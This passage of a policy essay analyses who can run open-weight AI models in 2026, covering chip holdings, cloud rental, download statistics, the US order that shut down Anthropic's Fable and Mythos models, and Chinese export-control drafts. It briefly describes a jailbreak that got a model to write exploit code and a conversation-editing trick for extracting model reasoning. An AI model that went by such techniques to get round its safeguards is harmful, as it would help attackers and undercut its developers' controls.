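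China's 5% leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Estimates of rented chips are even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents and treats the low end as more likely. A study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts all these sources and arrives at 4.6 million for 2026, according to the Russian trade report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026).

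Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has the most computing capacity of any AI data centre, has about 14 times as much as Horinger.

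Most of that difference comes from electrical power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts of computing power in operation there, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists 946 megawatts for Colossus 2, about five and a half times as much. The rest comes from the chips, which do about two and a half times as much calculation per megawatt at Colossus 2.

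Smaller countries are further behind, but some are adding computing capacity or planning to. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral was bringing a cluster of 13,800 recent Nvidia chips into service, and that South Korea had a national programme for 260,000. Many such plans are still mostly unbuilt. Of the capacity in the newest Nvidia systems that the index tracks, just under 5% was running and roughly 80% had only been announced.

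The table converts some of these figures into numbers of eight-chip machines that could run K3, assuming the holder used all its capacity to run the model.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | Machines that could run K3 |
|---|---|---|
| A firm with one machine | 20 | 1 |
| Mistral's French cluster | 34,500 | 1,700 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 4,000 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 55,000 |
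| OpenAI (rented, end of 2025) | 1.74 million | 87,000 |
| Google (owned, end of 2025) | 5 million | 250,000 |

The conversion is crude because it counts only speed of calculation, and Huawei's chips also differ from Nvidia's in memory. Still, Horinger looks much smaller than Colossus 2 but far larger than anything a Chinese newspaper or law firm could own. A chip shortage that holds China back against the United States therefore does not leave its government weak relative to its own citizens.

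Most of the owners in Epoch's data are companies, though. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that its "China" category does not mean the Chinese government owns the chips. A president or party leader has to buy, borrow or seize this capacity before using it, and how easily they can do so varies widely by country.

### Renting chips

Someone who can't spend $1 million on a machine can rent one. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of the price. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and had an average of about a million H100-equivalents that year, so it paid a little under $2 an hour for each. At that rate, plus the 30% price rise in 2026, a machine with eight B300s would cost about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day. OpenAI buys in bulk, so a small customer would pay more.

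Even at twice that price, a local newspaper could run K3 for a day to go through a large leak. Renting the 82 machines in the earlier example for 88 hours would cost about $360,000, compared with $82 million to buy them. Many more organisations can therefore afford short, intensive jobs than can afford to buy the machines. Those with their own data centres still have an advantage in continuous work, such as monitoring a whole country's messages.

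Most people can use a large open model even more cheaply by paying a cloud company that has already loaded it. Epoch AI notes that the big American cloud companies offer open-weight models as well as closed ones. The customer pays only for the text the model reads and writes, and doesn't have to pay for 1.56 terabytes of memory to ask one question.

But the government can order a cloud company to stop renting chips to the newspaper. The company knows who is paying, can see how many chips a customer uses, and can end the service within minutes. The newspaper would still have its copy of K3 but nothing to run it on. It could switch to a smaller or foreign provider if that provider had spare chips and did not fear the same government.

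American officials already treat rented chips as a gap in export controls on China. *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (IANS, 2026) describes a bill that two members of Congress introduced in June to let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. By November the department had issued a regulation restricting China's remote access to advanced chips (Kurland et al., *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, 2026).

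These measures target foreign customers, so to enforce them a cloud company has to find out which of its customers are foreign. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses American chips unless it requires providers to check their customers' identities. If such checks covered everyone, they would also produce a list of the Americans who rent large amounts of computing capacity, which a president could misuse in the same way as a register of chips.

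### What downloads measure

Download counts are the most common evidence that open models have spread power widely. The largest study of them, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), used Hugging Face's own records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted each user at most once a day per model and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Those models were fewer than half of the ones on the site but accounted for 97.6% of the downloads.

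Raw download counts exaggerate the popularity of old models because some software downloads them automatically without anyone using them. For example, one widely used program for running models downloaded an old Meta model every time the program's developers tested their code. In most comparisons, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. In some, they also credited an adapted model to the developer of the original.

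They measured concentration partly with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to study monopolies. If *s*ᵢ is the share of downloads that goes to developer *i*, the index is:

*H* = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ²

The index would be 0.1 for ten developers with equal shares and 1 for a monopolist. It fell steeply as Google, Meta and OpenAI, which together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, lost share. The release of Stable Diffusion, an open model for making pictures, then drew in thousands of hobbyists who published their own versions. Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% to 37%, while the share of individuals with no listed organisation rose from 17% to 39%.

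In 2025 concentration began to rise again, this time around Chinese companies. Among models less than a year old, Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads and US models had 15.8%. Two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, together had 14%.

The study is good evidence about who supplies open models but much weaker evidence about who gains power from them, because it traces the countries of the developers, not those of the people who download the models. Longpre and colleagues call downloads "at best proxies" for use. A student who downloads a model and forgets about it counts as one download, and so does a ministry that downloads a model once and copies it onto a thousand of its own machines.

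Most downloads are also of small models. The mean size of a downloaded model in 2025 was about 20 billion weights, but the median was only 406 million, about one seven-thousandth of K3's size. Many of the popular ones classify text or find faces in pictures, and would be little help with the strategy or hacking that people who write about coups worry about. The mean had grown far faster than the median, which Longpre and colleagues interpret as a growing gap between a few users with powerful machines and everyone else.

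One trend does favour ordinary users. Groups that specialise in shrinking and repackaging other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A common way to shrink a model is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from sixteen bits to four cuts the memory a model needs by three quarters, but usually reduces its quality somewhat. Without these groups, many models would be too large for the people who now run them.

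### Which users gain

Individuals can run a modestly capable assistant privately on their own machines, and they can use a much better one for as long as somebody will rent it to them. Premise 4 is therefore only partly true for individuals. A dissident whose government monitors the cloud companies would have to rely on the assistant that runs on their laptop.

Firms, universities and large newspapers gain considerably more. A million-dollar machine costs a small fraction of what they would spend to train a comparable model, and it keeps working if a foreign supplier withdraws its service. For them, premise 4 is true for most tasks that a few dozen or a few hundred agents can handle. But their own government can easily find them, and they have licences, contracts and bank accounts to lose.

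Smaller states probably gain the most from open-weight models, because few of them could train a model like K3. France and South Korea still depend on other countries for new chips, but each can run thousands of copies of such a model on chips inside its borders, where neither the US nor the Chinese government can directly switch them off. A foreign government can therefore no longer monopolize AI at K3's level, even if it controls most of the world's chips.

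The United States and China gain less new ability from an open-weight release, because companies in both countries already build models at least as good. But both countries can run any released model on far more chips, including one released by a critic of the government. If a newspaper can run K3 on one machine and a security agency can run it on a thousand, both can do things they could not do before, but the agency can do far more of them.

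## Case study: what Washington could do to hosted and downloadable models in 2026

In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of the world's strongest hosted models within hours. A month later, officials considered restricting a Chinese model that anyone could download but did not ban it. The comparison is useful but uneven, because Anthropic is an American company with American staff, customers and contracts, while Moonshot AI, which made the downloadable model, is in China. Part of the difference in outcome comes from the developers' locations and would remain even if they had released their models in the same way.

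### A voluntary review

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process for examining the most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help officials choose those partners.

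Participation was voluntary for developers. Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence to develop, publish or release a model. The clause covers open-weight models as well as hosted ones because it mentions publication.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that stayed out of the voluntary system might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. They also thought the system could become the basis for more substantial oversight. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his government used a much older power that gave companies less choice.

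### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

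These terms did not cut off American customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed online.

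Lutnick needed no new law, court order or public comment period, only the cooperation of one company, Anthropic, which ran the servers. Anthropic made the order public. A US official then confirmed it to Bloomberg for *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Bloomberg published the letter itself four days after Anthropic received it.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

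The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should prevent. Amazon's chief executive told the government about it.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling "the operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

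On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It understood the technique to consist mostly of asking Fable to read a particular program's code and fix the flaws. The model had found a few minor flaws that were already known. The letter contained no details of the security concern, and the government had given Anthropic only spoken evidence.

On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

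Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak look harmless, but its later account is specific enough for Amazon or the government to contradict, and it includes the awkward detail about exploit code. Anthropic and the government also disagreed less about the facts than their language suggests, since both accepted that somebody had got past a safeguard. The government was worried about what else the same jailbreak might produce, while Anthropic was judging what it had produced so far.

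Even if the danger was serious, a ban on all foreign nationals was an odd remedy. It did not require Anthropic to fix anything, and Rozenshtein points out that controls on foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to make a fix.

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. It had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. These events show that an official could use the same letter to punish a company and that outsiders would struggle to recognize the motive, though they don't prove that Commerce acted out of spite.

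### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes its main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to the organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Fable, the public version, remained unavailable.

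The controls lasted 18 days. The government withdrew them on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Fable returned the next day.

To reach this outcome, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. Some of this extended work Anthropic was already doing, but the government still ended the dispute with more access to the company's unreleased models than it had before.

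Lutnick wrote in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any requirement for approval.

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would release its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It did so at the government's request, without needing a letter, and called the arrangement a short-term step. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. Such a request is much harder to refuse when the government has just shut down a competitor's product.

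### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce relied on two legal powers. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

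Both powers also require an export. Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers, and a customer in Toronto sent a question and got text back. The case for an export would have been strong if Anthropic had sent the weights to Canada.

Under Commerce's broader "deemed export" rule, if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. The rule would probably cover a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights. It is much less clear that it would cover an ordinary customer, because the customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

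Commerce's earlier positions make its case harder to argue. In a 2016 rule, it said that a brief look at an item does not necessarily count as a release, and neither does merely potential access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests many members thought the department lacked it.

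The government's best reply is that selling a model's answers gives away part of the technology if a foreign laboratory can use them to train a good imitation, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to recovering source code from machine-readable object code. A skilled person can do that, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Distillation is also slow and imperfect, so treating it more strictly would be strange. A court might still do so, since distillation has become a cheap way to build a rival product.

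Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some individual answers are controlled technology. For example, an answer explaining how to build a restricted hacking tool might be "information necessary" to develop that tool. This theory fits the rules better, but it would justify blocking only particular answers, while the letter covered the whole model, including ordinary uses such as help with spreadsheets.

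Anthropic also had a possible defence in the exception for published software, which leaves widely disseminated software outside the export rules. The exception fits Fable imperfectly, because nobody outside the company could obtain a copy, but it still complicates the government's position. It is hard to call using Fable an export unless use reveals enough to amount to releasing the technology. If it does, Anthropic had already released that technology to a very large number of people before the letter arrived.

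No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable. It asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The case was still pending when Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

The order therefore worked for 18 days even though its legal theory might well have failed in court. A company that receives such a letter has hours to decide whether to obey or risk penalties, usually before any judge has considered whether the letter is lawful. Anthropic obeyed while publicly disagreeing. An executive that wants a quick result can find a tool in legally doubtful power over a hosted model that is almost as useful as clear legal authority.

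### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*, and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, officials in Washington argued about whether to keep Americans from using the model.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported on 20 July 2026 that K3 had revived an older plan. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reported that the Commerce Department had drafted rules as early as summer 2025 to keep Chinese open models out of American supply chains. Advisers who preferred light regulation had blocked those rules. By July 2026, some of the people in the White House had changed, and those who wanted restrictions had regained influence.

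Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists the options that officials had considered since 2025. Trump could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models unless they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Commerce could put the developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, or restrict their models as a danger to supply chains. The NSA and the White House cyber office could publish a warning. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also said sanctions were "on the table".

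Officials justified these plans partly as a response to theft. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an April memo in which Kratsios accused foreign companies of exploiting American models. He later accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Moonshot denied distilling any other company's model to make K3. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought that, given the timeline, there was little chance Fable 5 had mattered to K3. The June shutdown supports his view, because customers could use Fable for only about three days in June and two weeks in July before K3 came out. Moonshot could still have distilled older Claude models, which stayed available throughout.

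American companies replied on 24 July with an open letter asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The list of signatories roughly doubled within a day, when OpenAI and Google joined, and reached 77 by the following Tuesday, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. By early September, Lawfare counted Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others. Anthropic and Amazon were not on the July list.

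In the August version of the letter, which Microsoft published, the signatories argue that relying on a few closed providers creates "single points of failure". Anthropic's customers had just experienced such a failure. The signatories also had commercial reasons, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Microsoft rents those chips out.

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July. He did not support a ban either, but he rejected the idea that open release makes powerful models safe. His main fear is that an authoritarian government might build stronger models than America's. That is a reason to limit what Chinese laboratories can train, but blocking American downloads would do nothing to address it.

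### What the government did next

The companies have mostly prevailed so far. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that the options had included banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

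By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, and it had no comprehensive distillation policy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a combination of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences. Private companies supplied the defences. Anthropic, for example, stopped customers from editing the record of a conversation, which had been a way to extract the model's reasoning.

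Commerce then issued a rule on 16 November covering advanced American chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting chips they could not import. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's stated purpose, to undermine the ability of companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models. The rule requires data centres to check who owns and controls their customers. It also requires exporters to get licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Lutnick judged that chips sent there were unusually likely to end up elsewhere.

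The rule took effect three days later. Commerce issued it as an "interim final" rule, which let the department skip the usual notice and public comment. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of a House committee on China welcomed the rule, saying it closed a gap that China had used for years.

Washington may not keep up this pressure. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them firmly, and expects Washington to do something in between.

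### Which users each measure would reach

A government that cannot recall a model can still act on the people and companies around it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), a Lawfare essay, argues that export controls can work after a model is published only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers et al., 2026), also in Lawfare, examines what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends a good deal on whom the government is trying to stop.

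Procurement bans are the easiest to enforce. The government can refuse to buy or use Chinese models without regulating anyone's speech or proving theft, and it can write the same condition into contracts with suppliers. A university with no federal contract could keep using the models. An official warning has no legal force, but a bank's lawyers might treat it as a rule.

A liability order for cloud companies would affect far more people. No host can honestly guarantee that a model with trillions of weights has no hidden weakness, so many would stop offering Chinese models. Their customers would lose access as suddenly as Fable's customers did, and few of K3's users could afford the hardware to run it themselves. The government might also press Hugging Face to take the files down. That would inconvenience newcomers but not affect companies that had the files on their own machines or rented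 from a host abroad.

Forbidding businesses to use the models at all would be harder. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce, because companies can run the files on private machines. A company could also fine-tune K3, rename it and build it into a product where an inspector might not recognise it. Most large companies would probably obey anyway, since they have auditors, insurers and employees who might report them, but a start-up with six employees might not.

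The legal basis for such a ban is also uncertain, though for different reasons than the June letter's. Just Security calls it puzzling to use export controls on what Americans bring in from abroad. A 2019 executive order on communications technology from foreign adversaries would suit a ban better. The Harvard essay considers that order a poor basis for the Fable letter because it was meant for imports, but Chinese weights are imports. However, the emergency-powers law behind American sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", and a company that had downloaded K3 would probably argue that the term covers a file of numbers free to anyone.

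Sanctions on Moonshot would stop Americans from paying it and would make American suppliers avoid it. That would hurt its paid hosted service more than its free downloads, because people can copy the files from anyone who already has them without dealing with Moonshot. If sanctions affected open models, it would mainly be by leaving Moonshot with less money and fewer chips to develop its next one.

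### Slowing the next release

The November chip rule targets that next model and has the best evidence of an effect of any of the measures. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 26 November that Z.ai had missed its schedule for GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion weights, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. The chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

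Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases. It expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Between releases, an open developer falls a day further behind for every day that closed models keep improving. Over a full cycle of *T* months, this adds an average of *T*/2 months to whatever lag the model had when it came out. Going from six months to 12 would therefore add:

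12/2 − 6/2 = 3 months

Just before each new release, the extra lag would be six months. The calculation assumes that each new model is as close to the frontier on release day as before, which is optimistic for a developer with fewer chips. It also covers only one developer, and others would fill some of the gaps. Z.ai itself released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

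Washington can probably delay the most advanced open-weight models by months, which matters to an executive that wants a decisive lead. The delay does less to give the executive exclusive possession of capable AI, because existing open models keep working. The rule may even have made those models slightly cheaper to run outside China. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% in November, to $7.19 an hour, as data centres in Asia looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones, though the drop may have had other causes.

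The licences for Brazil, Malaysia and the other three countries also give Washington some say over who can run open models there. A government in one of them can download K3 without asking anyone, but it now needs American permission to buy more of the best chips to run it on.

### Publishing weights in the United States

Distance gives American developers of open models less protection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of some advanced closed models under export control but exempted published weights. According to Reddie, the exemption was practical because nobody can contain weights once they are published. The Commerce Department announced the rule's repeal in May 2025.

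That reasoning protects a model only after publication. Before then, the weights are a private file on a company's servers, and sending them abroad looks more like an ordinary export than sending Fable's answers did. Commerce could plausibly send an American laboratory an is-informed letter the day before the laboratory uploads a model, when the exception for published software would not yet apply. Trump's June order does not authorise compulsory licences for publication, but Lutnick still used export law ten days later.

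The laboratory could then turn to the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and the encryption cases of the 1990s never settled the status of code that people cannot read. Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. Judge Fletcher's objections to the encryption rules suggest that these protections might be narrow grounds for refusal, a deadline for the decision and a court that can overturn it. The June letter, which Rozenshtein calls "standardless", is an example of what happens without them.

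### The three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had for regulating frontier AI early that month. None is law. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement that Trump's June order disclaims. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures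 would take 18 months to start.

These bills would replace the doubtful theory behind the Fable letter with a clear power from Congress. That would strengthen the executive, because a company could no longer argue that the government had no authority to stop a release. But it might also restrain the executive, since a judge could compare each decision with the standard in the law. Anthropic had asked for something like this in June, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. Much would depend on whether the president could dismiss the regulator at will. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a president could not use them to remove those laws.

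A power to block releases is strongest against an American company that wants to publish weights, because it applies before publication, after which no one can stop the weights from spreading. It would be much weaker against Moonshot, which can upload a model from Beijing. If Congress blocked American open models but not Chinese ones, the public would depend more on releases that the Chinese leadership could stop.

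### Could Fable's users have switched?

Most people who lost Fable in June did not need an open model, because they could use Anthropic's previous model (Opus 4.8) or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, neither of which was restricted. Kimi K2.7 would have done as well at finding simple flaws in a program, the work that caused the dispute.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody 2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the alternatives included American hosted models that the government had chosen not to restrict, so the order would have looked rather pointless even if no open model had existed. Anthropic's concessions explain the reversal at least as well, as does the government's worry, which Rozenshtein mentions, that a long ban would damage confidence in the American AI industry.

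Open models would have mattered more if the government had switched off every leading American model at once. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that same month, was about as capable overall as a closed model six months older. A software company could have kept working with it, with more mistakes and some days lost to rewriting its tools. Legion's lawsuit is a reason not to assume that changing models is painless. Its developers could still use every other model on the market, yet the company told the court that its survival was at stake, though plaintiffs who want an urgent order tend to describe the harm in strong terms.

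Mythos's users had no real substitute. Even K3, released a month later, scored less than half as high as the leading American models on the hardest hacking test in the joint British and American assessment. A power company that relied on Mythos to find its own weaknesses had to wait for Lutnick to put the company on his list. According to The Next Web, the NSA had been using Mythos while the administration opposed giving more civilians access. The executive could therefore decide who had access to the most capable models and keep using them itself.

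Foreign users gained the most from having an alternative. Lutnick aimed the June order at them, and he could have issued a similar order for every hosted model in the United States. He had no similar way to take GLM-5.2 from a Canadian programmer running it on a machine in Canada.

The July dispute also offers some evidence for premise 5, though of an unexpected kind. Officials had several ways to make Chinese models hard to use in the United States, but according to the New York Times, they held back because American companies objected. The companies objected partly because they or their customers already used open models and would have lost money. Open weights therefore restrained the president by giving rich firms a financial reason to keep the models available. This restraint depends on the firms' interests, and few of them would have the same reason to object if an order affected only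 a newspaper or a dissident.

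## Case study: Beijing's power over the supply of open models

Washington can slow the companies that make Chinese open models, but Beijing can order them to stop releasing weights. Beijing's power is a serious problem for premise 2, that someone outside any one executive's reach will keep releasing weights. In August 2026, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT 2026) counted four Chinese models among the five best open models.

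### Why Chinese companies publish

A shortage of chips explains much of this. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) begins its account of China's open models in late 2022, when the United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Chinese developers had to catch up using less hardware.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the China technology researcher Graham Webster points out that a company with too few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own chips, and the company still gets attention, which helps it find investors and staff.

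BOFIT adds that developers hope to earn money later by selling cloud computing and support to businesses that build products on their models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how low prices and open weights attract users, whose adaptations attract more users. By March 2026 people had published over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, the largest such family on Hugging Face.

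These reasons are commercial and could stop applying to a company with enough chips to serve its own customers. Baidu published weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, but has kept its very large ERNIE 5.0 closed.

### Why the state has allowed it

Webster thinks the Chinese government gains prestige and business from open models. R1 showed China was closer to the frontier than many of its own officials had probably thought. Foreign companies that build on Qwen may buy Alibaba's cloud services. Cheap open models also put pressure on the prices charged by American companies, whose government restricts China's access to chips.

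In September a Chinese assistant minister of commerce announced that people had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times, according to Yangcheng Pai's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion downloads of all countries' models up to August 2025, after removing repeats and little-used models. The periods and methods differ, so the official number is better evidence of the ministry's pride in open models than of how many people use them.

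Open models also help Chinese diplomacy. In July, at a conference in Shanghai, China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization. None of its 29 founding signatories is a major Western democracy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the organization as an effort to build infrastructure and skills in poorer countries.

President Xi Jinping told the conference that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster concludes that the leadership wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, although some listeners thought Xi had settled the matter. Webster points out that Xi went on to call for "security and controllability" and ended with a warning about loss of control. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed.

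### Talks behind closed doors

Officials were already discussing limits when Xi spoke. The talks began in June under the commerce ministry, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that the ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). Reuters reported that the talks covered foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

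Yet leaders of Chinese laboratories at the Shanghai conference reported no government pressure to close their models. Both accounts could be true, since officials can consult a company about a future rule without telling it to stop publishing. Asia Society suspected that openness would not last as long as the laboratories believed.

The companies seem to have influenced the result. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, quotes lawyers who took part in the consultations as saying the technical entries kept changing as the industry developed and the published version reflected many of the companies' requests. The account has an obvious interest in making the process look friendly, but the draft does contain exceptions companies would have wanted.

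### What the October draft covers

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Twenty-three concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment.

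Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, sets out the thresholds for large models. A model's core technology would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- the model has at least two trillion weights
- its ability ranks in the world's top ten

The first threshold is high. By Epoch AI's estimate, training R1 took about 4% as many calculations. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for basic training, *C*, at about six for each weight in use and each token of text:

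*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of weights in use at a time and *D* is the number of tokens. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so its training would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ calculations, far more than developers have usually reported using. Later training by trial and error would add more calculations, but a model built like K3 will probably cross the size threshold first.

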